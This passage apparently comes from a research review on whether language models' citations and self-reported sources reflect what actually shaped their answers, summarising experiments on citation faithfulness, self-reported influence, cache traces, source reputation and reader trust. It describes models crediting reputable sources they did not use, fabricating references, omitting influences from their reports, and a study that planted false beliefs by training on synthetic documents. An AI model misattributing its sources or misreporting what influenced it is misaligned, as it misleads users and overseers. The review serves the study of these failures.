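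In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model also did something the researchers had not planned for. It gave the false value from the passages, but mentioned the value it remembered and objected that the source looked wrong. The 13.3 per cent figure includes these answers as claims from the passages, and would rise to 20 per cent without them. Such an answer is more useful to a reader than either value alone, because it reveals the conflict.

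#### How much the rate depends on the edit

An early version of the experiment changed facts in the passages but not in their titles. If a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" gave the year as 2029, the model could take the right year from the title, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the answer came from its memory. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent.

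The size of the change also matters. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory for 4.6 per cent of claims when the false year was two to five years off, and for 16.3 per cent when it was 120 to 200 years off. Rejecting a wildly wrong date is good judgement, so the smallest edits come closest to measuring an answer's origin. The paper therefore describes what it measures as "resistance to contradicting evidence" rather than origin in general.

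The test probably misses many unnecessary citations. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value without any passages for 220 of 425 claims, but for 191 of those 220, it switched to the false value when the researchers altered the passages. The researchers therefore counted the 191 claims as coming from the passages. If they had removed the passages instead, they would have counted the same claims as independent of the passages, because the model would still have given the right value.

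Both ways of counting are reasonable, but they measure different things. A model that learned 1887 in training and is also given an encyclopedia article that states it may change its answer if the article changes, even though it would have answered 1887 without the article. By the first standard, 8.2 per cent of this model's claims did not depend on the passages, compared with about half by the second.

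### Why checking for support doesn't reveal the problem

The standard way to evaluate a citation is to have a second model, the checker, score whether the passage implies the claim. *Cited but Unused* tested whether low scores could identify the claims that came from memory. It measured how often a random claim from memory scored lower than a random claim from the passages, which would happen half the time by chance. With the main checker, this rate ranged from 0.45 to 0.55 across the six models, and no model's rate differed reliably from chance. Three other checkers did no better.

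The paper explains its result by saying that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with what it has written. This is right for ordinary use, where a passage can support a claim whether the claim came from memory or from the passage. But it doesn't explain the experimental result well, because the researchers had removed the true value from the passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the model's value for none of the 35 claims from memory, but for 96.5 per cent of the cited claims from the passages. Searching the cited passage for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The low scores therefore show that the checkers were bad at noticing a changed date, and they aren't needed to argue that support cannot establish origin.

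Comparing the probability of each possible value with and without the passages was more informative. This reached 0.79 on average, but it mostly detects whether the model could already answer without the passages. At best, 45 per cent of the claims it flagged came from memory, so a warning based on it would flag more sound citations than unsound ones.

### How one model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find what makes it add a citation. They gave it short factual questions, once with a document containing the answer and once with an unrelated document of the same form. Then they copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured how far the preference for starting a citation moved:

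score = (preference after copying − preference with the unrelated document) ÷ (preference with the relevant document − preference with the unrelated document)

A score of 1 means that the copied part restored the whole preference for citing, and 0 means that it had no effect.

No single part controlled the decision. One of the strongest effects came from the place where the question repeats a name from the document. If the document says "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question asks for the capital of Uganda, the model's state at the second "Uganda" carries information about the match. Copying only that state from one run to another could restore or break the citation, even though both runs used the same question. The researchers had expected the model's state at the answer to have a larger effect if citing depended on how the model produced the answer.

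They conclude that a shortcut running in parallel with answering may determine whether the model cites a document. That would explain why four planted words can trigger a citation. But they did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they could not test how far the two processes overlap. The unrelated documents also lacked both the name and the answer. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would have been a better test of whether a matching name is enough to trigger a citation.

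The parts they identified affect whether the model cites a document. Strengthening them by a fifth restored more than 90 per cent of missing citations, and weakening others removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. A developer could use this to make a model cite more or less often, but citing more often would not necessarily make its citations more faithful.

### Asking models what influenced their answers

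A citation indicates only indirectly what the model used. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked models to say directly what they had used. They gave the models questions along with a user's tentative suggestion, and told them to end each answer with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none".

To find out whether a suggestion had mattered, they removed it and asked the question four more times. A suggestion counted as influential if the model had given the suggested answer with it present but gave that answer at most once in the four repeats. It counted as not influential if the model had rejected it, or gave the same answer at least three times without it. They scored the models by balanced accuracy:

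balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of other suggestions not credited)

A model that always credits the suggestion, never does, or guesses at random scores 0.50. The eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions. Six of them show the range:

| Model | Influential suggestions credited | Other suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
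|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Most of the models failed by not mentioning suggestions that had changed their answers. GPT-5 mini often credited suggestions, but it did so nearly as often when they had made no difference. Suggestions rarely changed these models' answers, so each model's score for influential suggestions is based on only 126 to 396 cases.

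#### Training on counterfactual labels

Zhou and colleagues then trained open models to do better, with a method they call CREDIT:

1. The model answers a question that comes with a suggestion or other information, and adds its line about what it relied on.
2. The researchers remove the information and ask again four times to determine whether it was influential.
3. They rewrite only the final line so that it is correct, leaving the reasoning and the answer alone.
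4. They fine-tune the model on the corrected responses.

This raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.86 on questions it had not seen in training. Three other open models reached 0.85 to 0.90. When the researchers shuffled the corrected lines between examples, the trained model scored 0.50, so the improvement came from the labels, not from practice at writing such lines. Training a model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning did not carry over to the final answer that the user sees. That model scored 0.74 in its reasoning and 0.50 in its answer.

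The 0.86 is less impressive than it looks, because simply crediting the suggestion whenever the answer agreed with it would score between 0.76 and 0.89. This crude rule does well because models seldom give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion led them to it. The harder cases are answers that agree with the suggestion, because the model might have given the same answer anyway. The crude rule scores 0.50 on these, while CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.77, which gives users information they could not see for themselves.

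The skill carried over to some other kinds of information. The score rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 for passages written to argue for a wrong answer, but it hardly improved for notes in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model. When a model was trained only on users' suggestions, its score for crediting web search results fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the trained models observe their own workings. A model might do well by estimating whether it would have known the answer unaided, although asking the untrained model whether it knew the answer worked less well than CREDIT. Zhou and colleagues also warn that users may take "none" as proof that an answer came from the model's own knowledge, but they did not test how users respond.

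### The trace left while answering

Models reported influence so badly before training that they might have been inventing the reports. After answering, a model could check whether its answer agrees with the document and say whatever sounds right. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested this on four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

They asked the model about simple facts, such as the capital of France, and gave it a one-sentence document that was true, false or irrelevant. After the model answered, they asked it whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. In the runs they kept, a model given "The capital of France is Tokyo" answered "Tokyo" and cited the document, while a model given a sentence about the capital of Canada answered "Paris" and cited its own knowledge.

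The experiments depend on the key-value cache. As a model processes text, it stores lists of numbers for each token and uses them when it writes later tokens. These numbers depend on all the preceding text, so the word "Paris" produces different numbers after a document about France than after one about Canada. The researchers could change parts of the cache after the model had answered and before they asked about the source.

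They first changed the document:

1. The model read that the capital of France is Tokyo, and answered "Tokyo".
2. The researchers deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with an irrelevant one, leaving the question and answer as they were.
3. They asked where the answer came from.

The model still named the document as its source every time. Conversely, when a model had answered "Paris" from memory and the researchers then inserted a document saying that Paris is the capital, it still named its own knowledge as the source. The models could quote the replacement documents on request, so they had access to them.

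Next, they changed the cache for the question and answer but not the document. They took two runs in which the model had answered "Paris", one after a supporting document and one after an irrelevant one, and copied the cached numbers for the question and answer from the first run into the second. The second run's text stayed the same, including its irrelevant document, but the model now named the document as its source. The opposite swap made it name its own knowledge. In all four models, every report matched the run the cache came from, and copying between runs with the same kind of document changed no reports. With longer passages from Wikipedia, 97 to 100 per cent of reports matched the run the cache came from.

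These results are strong evidence that the model did not simply invent its report after answering. If the model had compared its answer with the document when asked about the source, replacing the document would have changed the report. If it had judged only by the words of the question and answer, two runs with identical words would have given identical reports. The report depended on a trace the model left in the cache while answering.

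The researchers also found a direction in the cached numbers that separates runs with a supporting document from runs with an irrelevant one. In the two smaller models, pushing the cache along this direction after the answer reversed nearly all reports, while random pushes of the same size reversed at most 1.1 per cent. With a document that said Tokyo, pushing towards memory during answering switched 71 per cent of one model's answers and 51 per cent of the other's to the remembered value, despite instructions to use the document.

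#### Whether the trace records use or availability

A model could leave a trace indicating that there was a supporting document even if it did not use that document. In the runs with a true document, the model read that Paris is the capital of France and named the document, but it would have answered "Paris" without it. By Zhou and colleagues' standard, the document was therefore not influential. A model that always named a supporting document when there was one would have behaved the same way in the cache swaps between these runs.

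Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a document's use from its availability. Steering changed the model's answers, which suggests some connection with use, but it might also work by making the document seem more or less relevant. They kept only runs in which the model gave the expected report before any editing, so their experiments explain where such reports come from but do not measure how often reports are accurate.

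This partly agrees with van Dort and Heuss, who found that the model's state at a repeated name in the question affects whether it cites. In three of the four models that Afendulev and colleagues studied, copying the cache for the question alone changed at least 75 per cent of reports, while copying it for the answer alone changed at most 3 per cent. That would make sense if the trace mostly records a match between question and document. But the researchers counted everything between the document and the answer as part of the question, including the point where the model chooses its first word, so the trace could also come from that choice.

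### From retrieved passages to training sources

A retrieved passage may also be a training source, as can easily happen with an encyclopedia article. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that a model can then write the same text whether it uses the retrieved copy or what it learned in training, so the output alone cannot show which it used.

Yu and colleagues compared models' internal states with and without a document in the prompt, and trained a classifier to tell from the difference whether the document was likely to have been in the training data. The classifier scored 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models, where 0.50 is chance, while methods that used only the probability of the text scored at most 0.60. The likely training documents were Wikipedia passages from before March 2017 and the others were from after February 2018, so the classifier may partly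 have detected the age of the text. It did no better than chance on another Wikipedia benchmark. The researchers say their method does not establish which source produced any individual answer.

A training source named by a model, like a cited passage, can support an answer without being where the answer came from. But the measured rates of 1.2 to 15.7 per cent don't estimate how often self-named training sources are wrong, because they concern a choice between a few passages and memory. When a model names a training source, the whole answer comes from memory, and the question is which of perhaps billions of documents put it there.

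The trace in the cache has no obvious counterpart in training either. It forms because the model processes the document and the question in the same conversation, whereas ordinary training keeps no such record of single documents. A model might therefore report correctly that an answer came from its own knowledge but have no basis for saying whether the source was the forum or the encyclopedia.

CREDIT could in principle help developers train models to name their training documents, since it needs only labels identifying which source changed an answer. Labeling a suggestion in the prompt requires generating four more answers, but labeling a training document would require retraining the model. When many documents repeat a fact, such as the Harrow Ness date, labels made by testing one document at a time would teach the model to name no source for it.

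## Whether models name reputable sources instead of real ones

Training leaves no record of which document a model learned a fact from, but a model asked for its source will often name one. One explanation, the reputation hypothesis, is that the model infers which source would be expected to contain such a fact and names that source. For Harrow Ness, the model would name the encyclopedia because encyclopedias usually cover lighthouses, even though it learned the date from the forum.

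The expected source depends on the topic as well as on prestige. The same model might name a medical journal for a drug's dose and a players' forum for a workaround for a video game bug. But for most factual questions, the expected source is also a respected one.

A model could pick up this habit from its training text, which contains many sentences in which people name their sources. Someone who first saw a date on a forum may well look it up and cite an encyclopedia. A model that learns to predict such sentences learns which sources people cite, and those may not be the sources from which it learned the fact.

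Human memory may work in a similar way. *Memory Traces* (2024) summarises the psychological theory of source monitoring, which holds that people usually work out where a memory came from while remembering, rather than retrieving a label that names the source. They use characteristics of the memory itself, such as the look of a page or the voice of a friend. A language model probably has much less of this information, so its inference would depend more on the fact alone.

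### A hundred facts and one encyclopedia

Suppose a model can state 100 facts. It learned 30 of them from an encyclopedia and 70 from forums, but it names the encyclopedia as the source of all 100. The encyclopedia contains 95 of them.

| Where the model learned the fact | In the encyclopedia | Not in the encyclopedia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Forums | 65 | 5 | 70 |
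| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Of the model's 100 attributions, 30 are true, but 95 pass a check for support. The check catches 5 of the 70 false ones, and removing those 5 would raise the share of true attributions only from 30 to 32 per cent.

Suppose a second model behaves in the same way but learned 90 of the facts from the encyclopedia. Its attributions would be true 90 per cent of the time, although they depend no more on its real sources than the first model's do. A high share of true attributions is therefore not enough to refute the hypothesis. An investigator has to find out whether the named source changes when the real source does.

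### The papers and authors that models name

Models can name sources they did not learn from, because some of the sources they name do not exist. In an example from *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs* (2024), LLaMA-2, an early open model, cited a fake article for its answer and summarised it. The model must have made up a reference that looked suitable.

When models name real papers, they tend to name heavily cited ones. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models for papers on about a hundred topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language technology, then looked up all 69,557 references in three scholarly databases. Depending on the model, between 11.4 and 56.8 per cent did not match a real paper closely enough to count as a match. The median matched paper had 359 to 1,132 citations, compared with 50 to 100 for the median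 paper in these fields.

The hypothesis predicts this result, but the models were asked for prominent work. One prompt was for "the most important and influential papers" on a topic, and another was for the most significant recent advances. A careful librarian would also have answered with highly cited work. Some prompts included a list of papers to choose from, and Naser gives only one median per model, so the figures may include papers from those lists. No model was asked where it had learned a particular fact.

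Naser also found that only 16.5 per cent of the titles named by a single model belonged to real papers, compared with 95.6 per cent of those named by three or more. Agreement between models is thus good evidence that a paper exists, but not that any of them learned from it, because models would also agree if they all named the expected source.

Models are also better at crediting famous authors for what they did write. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, asked eleven models who had written short quotations. Every model was more accurate for more famous authors, with fame measured by the number of Google results for the author's name. Even the best model was right for only about 27 per cent of the quotations.

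A model that guessed famous names whenever it was unsure would produce this pattern, since its guesses would be right only when the author was famous. But a model that had read more about famous authors would produce it too. Checking whether models' wrong answers name people more famous than the true authors would be more informative.

Another of their results is harder to explain by the amount of relevant text in the models' training data. They built their dataset, AttriBench, so that groups of authors were equally famous on average. GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet still attributed quotations correctly about 10 percentage points more often for White men than for White women, Black men or Black women. For part of the dataset, they also counted web pages containing both the exact quotation and its author's name. These counts were similar for all four groups, and marginally higher on average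 for Black women than for White men.

Perhaps the models attribute quotations to the kind of people who tend to say quotable things. Berman and colleagues suggest that a model without an exact memory of a quotation may infer that "this is the type of quotation that [author] would have said". However, counts of web pages are only a rough guide to training data, and the author of a quotation is not necessarily its training source. A model could correctly credit a novelist with a line it learned from a website of inspirational quotations.

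### The sources that models believe

The hypothesis also requires models to have some idea of which sources are reputable, and there is good evidence that they do. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables about an invented person, building or other subject. The tables disagreed about one detail, such as a date of birth. The researchers asked for that detail with and without naming a source for each table, and measured the difference:

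preference for source A over source B = chance of A's answer with the sources named − chance of A's answer with no sources named

The sources were also invented, so the models could not have known them from training. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Between two newspapers, the models tended to favor the one with the larger circulation, and between two social media users, the one with more followers.

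Repetition overrode this ranking. When the researchers showed a social media user's table twice, every model preferred its answer to the government agency's, even though no second person had confirmed it. If training works similarly, a model could learn a date from three hundred forum posts but name the encyclopedia as its source because of the encyclopedia's reputation, as in the Harrow Ness example. But the researchers put these tables in the prompt, and repetition in a prompt may work differently from repetition in training.

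Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and type of comparison, the stated preference was in the same direction as the model's behaviour but significantly stronger. In another 38, it was significantly opposed to the behaviour. When tables from younger and older people disagreed, two models favoured the younger people's, but rated older people as more credible when asked. A model's statement about which source it trusts therefore does not reliably indicate which one it follows. Similarly, models often fail to report which parts of a prompt changed their answers.

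Models' preferences also depend on the subject. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that when the content was the same, models favoured a leading language-technology conference for papers on language and a leading computer-vision conference for papers on vision. This fits the idea that models favour the source expected for a subject better than the idea that they follow a fixed ranking by prestige.

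Such preferences can outweigh the quality of what a source offers. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested 12 models on tasks such as choosing a hotel or a paper to cite. The models chose the worse of two items about two thirds of the time when it came from a source they preferred and the better item came from one they tended to avoid. Filling in missing information about the items weakened the preference, so the models may have been using the source to guess what they had not been told. A model asked where it learned a fact is also missing information, so it may rely on its source preferences in the same way.

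A source's name can affect a model's answers even if the source does not exist. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, placed each web page's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text during most of a model's training. They then placed domains before test questions. On a test of common sense, the model scored 54.7 per cent with no domain, 60.9 per cent with a trivia site's domain, and 53.6 per cent with the domain of an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. A domain they had made up, factquizmaster.com, also improved some scores. The model had evidently learned to predict from a domain what kind of text would follow.

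However, the experiments on preferences and web addresses start with a named source and measure what the model does with the content. The reputation hypothesis is about the reverse direction, from a fact to the name of a source. Models that learn a connection in one direction often fail to learn it in reverse, so a model that gives more weight to encyclopedias doesn't necessarily name them as its sources. The studies of papers and quotations do test the direction from content to source, but they cannot separate the effect of a source's reputation from the effect of what was in the models' training data.

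### When the reputable source may be the real one

The main alternative explanation is that models name reputable sources because they actually learned from those sources. Famous works appear more often in training data, and models may also learn more from text that looks reliable.

How often an author appears in training text is hard to separate from how famous the author is. Berman and colleagues counted how often each author's name appears in Dolma, a large open collection of training text. On a logarithmic scale, these counts correlated with the Google counts at 0.85 and 0.77 in the two versions of their dataset.

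But a paper's title can appear in the training data more often than the paper itself. A paper with a thousand citations has its title in a thousand reference lists, so a model has many chances to learn the title. It may still have learned the paper's main finding from news stories and blog posts. The rival explanation requires the model to have learned the finding from the paper itself, and citation counts don't measure that.

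#### Do models learn more from reliable text?

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that they can. They worked with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and gave famous people meaningless aliases, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained the model on statements of who each alias was, along with questions and answers about the aliases. Each statement began with one of two random strings of letters. Statements with the first string agreed with the answers, and statements with the second did not.
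2. They trained it on new statements about new aliases, using both strings but no questions.
3. They asked questions about the new aliases.

The model did better on aliases introduced by the string that had been reliable before. Nothing else distinguished the two groups, so the model had learned to learn more from statements with that string. The effect was small, and on one test the model did better on statements with a string it had never seen before than on those with either familiar string, a result the researchers could not explain.

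*Physics of Language Models* suggests that labeling useful text can make a large difference when most of the training text is useless. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies mixed with seven times as much junk text. The junk cut how much useful knowledge the models could store by a factor of 20, but by only a factor of 2 when a special marker preceded every useful biography, as a web address might. Nobody told the models what the marker meant. But the useful text was text about people who came up often, so the result is about frequency as much as reliability.

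With real web pages, labels help for reasons that may have little to do with reputation. Gao and colleagues found that a model trained with domain names matched an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. They conclude from tests with scrambled addresses that the main benefit comes from grouping pages by source, which does not require a recognisable name. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) is consistent with this, as it found that full web addresses sped up training while broad labels for quality and topic did not. But *Beyond URLs* (2025) got a similar gain from detailed quality scores.

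In the most direct test, making documents look more credible had almost no effect on how much a model believed them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted false facts in a 70-billion-parameter model by training it on tens of thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook pages. They then rewrote the documents to mention well-known people and institutions, fictional ones, or none. The model believed the false facts to about the same degree in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some measures, but it changed more than how credible the documents looked.

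These results don't necessarily conflict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on examples where one label was right and another wrong, whereas Slocum and colleagues changed only names. A small advantage for credible documents might also make no visible difference when so many documents repeat a claim. The rival explanation for the Harrow Ness date would hold only if the encyclopedia's reputation made one article outweigh three hundred posts, and nothing in these experiments suggests an effect that large.

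#### Learning from a source without being able to name it

Even if models learn more from reliable text, they may be unable to identify that text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect, from the model's internal states as it answered questions, which string had introduced each alias. The classifier failed when the string came first, as in the main experiment, but succeeded when the string came between the alias and the person's name.

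When a label comes at the start of a text, the model never has to predict it from the fact that follows. This may be why identifiers at the beginning of a document mostly failed when Khalifa and colleagues trained a model to name its sources. Gao and colleagues also put their web addresses first, and did not train the model to predict them. So a model could learn a fact from an encyclopedia, learn it better because of the encyclopedia's label, and still have to guess when asked for the source. It might then name the encyclopedia correctly, but only because encyclopedias are reputable, as the reputation hypothesis proposes.

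### Planting facts in a forum

The two explanations make different predictions about facts that appear only in disreputable places. If a fact exists in forum posts and nowhere else, the encyclopedia cannot be its source, however often the encyclopedia appears in the training data and however well the model learns from it. An experiment could work like this:

1. Invent several hundred facts on different topics, such as the opening years of imaginary lighthouses and ways around faults in imaginary video games.
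2. Assign each fact at random to a forum or an encyclopedia, with the same number of documents and similar wording in both. Put the site's name after the fact, so that the model has a fair chance of learning the connection.
3. Train the model on the documents, and keep only the facts that it can then state.
4. Ask where it learned each fact, offering the forum, the encyclopedia and "I don't know".
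5. Show each fact to a copy of the model that never trained on the documents, and ask where it would expect to find such a fact.

The result could be a single number:

dependence on the real source = share of encyclopedia facts credited to the encyclopedia − share of forum facts credited to the encyclopedia

A model that always named the right site would score 1, and one whose answers didn't depend on where it had learned the facts would score about 0, even if it named the encyclopedia every time. A model that credited the encyclopedia with 92 per cent of the encyclopedia's facts and 88 per cent of the forum's would score 0.04, and nearly all of its correct answers would be due to chance.

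A score near 0 would not confirm the hypothesis on its own, because a model that chose sites at random would get the same score. The fifth step distinguishes these two cases. If the trained model names the same sites as the untrained copy, it is probably naming the expected source. The game facts help show whether the model is naming the expected source or just a prestigious one, since a model that names the expected source should credit the forum with these facts even when it learned them from the encyclopedia. The fifth step would also be a useful check on Steerling-8B's dataset shares.

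A limited literature search found no examples of this experiment. Slocum et al. came close. They planted facts in documents and varied the reputation of the people and institutions mentioned, but they measured what the model believed. Khalifa et al. and Huang et al. trained models to name sources but did not assign facts at random to reputable and disreputable ones.

Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. Slocum and colleagues spent about 80 dollars generating 40,000 documents for a typical false fact, and 10,000 were enough to implant the more plausible facts. An experimenter could also start with the models from that study and ask them where the planted facts came from.

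One of the researchers' examples suggests that the answers would be worth having. Besides documents, they tried training on synthetic conversations, including one that promotes the false claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F. The imagined user asks for authoritative sources, and the assistant recommends a standard baking textbook and material from two cookery schools. The researchers had made up the claim, so it came from none of these sources. The example doesn't test the hypothesis, because the language model that wrote the conversation was supposed to make the claim convincing. But a model trained on the conversation would be learning to credit the textbook with a claim that came from synthetic data.

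Researchers could also look for the effect in existing results. For example, Huang and colleagues' model cited Wikipedia's article on Copenhagen for a basketball date that came from an invented document, perhaps only because the article's title matched the question. Reputation would be a better explanation if the model's wrong citations for invented facts went to Wikipedia much more often than to web pages whose titles matched equally well.

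## Whether readers' confidence becomes better founded

In an invented experiment, readers rate from 0 to 100 how confident they are in a set of answers, some right and some wrong. The table shows the average ratings with and without sources beneath the answers.

| Display | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without sources | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| With sources | 85 | 80 | 5 |

The gap between readers' confidence in right answers and in wrong ones has halved, so their confidence has become a poorer guide to which answers they should doubt. A company that measured only average trust would still call the sources a success.

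Researchers also measure calibration, which is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Calibration can improve while the gap shrinks. If 84 per cent of the answers in the example were right, readers' average confidence would be about 68 without sources and 84 with them. The sources would have corrected readers' overall underconfidence but made wrong answers harder to pick out. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses the term discrimination for the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and illustrates how it differs from calibration with models' own confidence scores. In its example, a model with well-calibrated scores has to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25 to 5 per cent.

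Readers are more likely to start out overconfident than underconfident. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared people's confidence in models' answers with how often the answers were right, and found that people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. A display that raises confidence in every answer would make this overconfidence worse.

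### Trust in answers with citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers cut longer ones to three sentences. Each participant saw answers with zero, one or five citations and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The citations appeared as numbers, and holding the mouse over a number revealed a web address. Some participants got random addresses, taken from the citations for other people's questions.

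GPT-4 had not used the pages in the valid citations to produce its answer either. The researchers' program added those citations after the answer was finished, by searching the web for pages relevant to it and citing the top results.

Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for differences between participants, Ding and colleagues estimated that citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but that random citations raised it by 0.27 points less than valid ones, or only about 0.13 points more than no citations. They conclude that even random citations raise trust, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. Their tests also treat about 3,000 ratings as independent, although each participant gave ten, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

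Participants checked citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, and more than half of the people who saw citations never checked any. When participants checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

Checking may not have caused the lower ratings, because participants chose which citations to check, and someone who already doubted an answer had more reason to look. Ding and colleagues interpret checking as a sign of distrust. To find out what checking does, researchers would have to tell randomly chosen participants to check. If it does lower ratings, that would be encouraging, because it would mean that readers stop giving an answer credit for a citation once they see that it is irrelevant. Seeing an irrelevant address had no significant effect on how participants rated the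 chatbot's next few answers.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 adults in the United States. Participants read answers from Google's AI search to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. Reference links increased their trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. It made no difference whether the links were all valid or included a broken or invented one. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers replaced only one link in each of seven answers. The other two answers already had invented references when Google produced them.

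Li and Aral also tested a display that highlighted statements in green if they had valid references and in orange if the researchers had found conflicting evidence online. The highlighting reduced trust, even when participants saw both colours. Lower trust is a sensible response to a disputed statement, and a careful reader might prefer this display, but a company that chose its displays by average trust would reject it.

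Neither experiment compared trust in right answers with trust in wrong ones. Ding and colleagues did not record whether GPT-4's answers were correct, and Li and Aral deliberately kept the wording of each answer the same. The experiments show that citations can raise average trust, which is the first half of the sceptics' case, but they can't show how citations affect the difference between trust in right answers and trust in wrong ones.

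### Choosing the better of two answers

Łajewska and Balog (*Trust Me on This*, 2026) came closer to measuring the gap, because they knew which of two answers was better. A program wrote the better answer from relevant passages that covered the question well. The weaker one came from passages on a single aspect of the topic, or from a model's parametric memory alone. Twenty-one crowd workers made a total of 300 comparisons. They chose the answer they trusted more, then saw the same pair with an explanation added and chose again.

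The three kinds of explanation were a list of supporting passages, links from each statement to its source, and a note on whether the answer left out important aspects. Workers trusted the better answer more in 84 comparisons without explanations and 165 with them. The links moved workers from the weaker to the better answer 27 times, the lists 23 times and the notes 19 times.

According to their written comments, workers often relied on sources for factual questions but dismissed them for matters of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best. They also preferred some weaker answers because these were clearer or gave more practical advice. Even with explanations, workers chose the better answer only 55 per cent of the time.

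The explanations were also unusually clear about missing sources. Beneath some weaker answers, workers read that the response "has no traceable origin", so they only had to believe the label to pick the better answer. A chatbot that finds citations to justify answers it has already written would put supporting sources beneath both. The sample was also small, with six workers making 180 of the 300 comparisons. No group chose twice without seeing an explanation, so some workers might have changed their minds anyway.

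### Accepting and rejecting answers

People may say they trust an answer and still not act on it, so Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured whether people adopted a model's answers as their own. They gave 308 participants eight difficult questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with a response from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but the researchers did not tell participants this. The responses included a paragraph of supporting text, three links, both, or neither.

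The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta, in per cent, and the gap in percentage points.

| Theta's response | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 | −11.0 |
| With links | 73.4 | 68.2 | +5.2 |
| With supporting text | 78.2 | 82.8 | −4.6 |
| With both | 79.9 | 76.9 | +3.0 |

When participants saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers probably sounded more plausible. When participants also saw links, they accepted right answers more often than wrong ones. Supporting text made them agree more, whether Theta was right or wrong.

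This is good evidence that sources can improve readers' decisions, because the researchers assigned the links at random and knew which answers were right. But the improvement was modest. Participants answered 44.5 per cent of the questions correctly when they saw only Theta's answer and 52.6 per cent when they also saw links, compared with the roughly 50 per cent they would have got by guessing at random.

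Confidence rose with less regard to whether Theta was right than agreement did. Participants rated their confidence in their own final answers from 1 to 7. Adding links to the bare answer raised the average from 4.55 to 5.50 when Theta was right, and from 4.92 to 5.43 when Theta was wrong. The difference between the two averages therefore improved from −0.37 to 0.07, but participants also became more confident on questions that most of them answered wrongly. These ratings differ slightly from confidence in Theta, because a participant who rejected a wrong answer had good reason to be confident.

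The best display also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose Theta had been right 90 per cent of the time and participants had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. They would have answered about 74 per cent of questions correctly with links and supporting text, compared with 69 per cent with links alone. The developer of an accurate model can improve readers' results just by persuading them to agree with it more often, even if they get worse at catching its mistakes.

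#### Links that Theta's text did not come from

In this experiment, ChatGPT wrote Theta's responses. Kim and colleagues then sent the same prompts to Perplexity, an AI search service, and added three of the links it returned. The linked pages played no part in producing the text, so the links were not faithful, but they still helped participants judge it, as the middle view predicts. However, all of the links were real and relevant, and Kim and colleagues expect that broken or useless ones would not help.

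Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time if they had opened a link and 24.2 per cent if they had not. When there were no links to open, they were right 19.5 per cent of the time. As with Ding and colleagues' citations, people chose whether to look, so part of the difference may be that careful people click more. Most of those who opened a link still accepted Theta's wrong answer.

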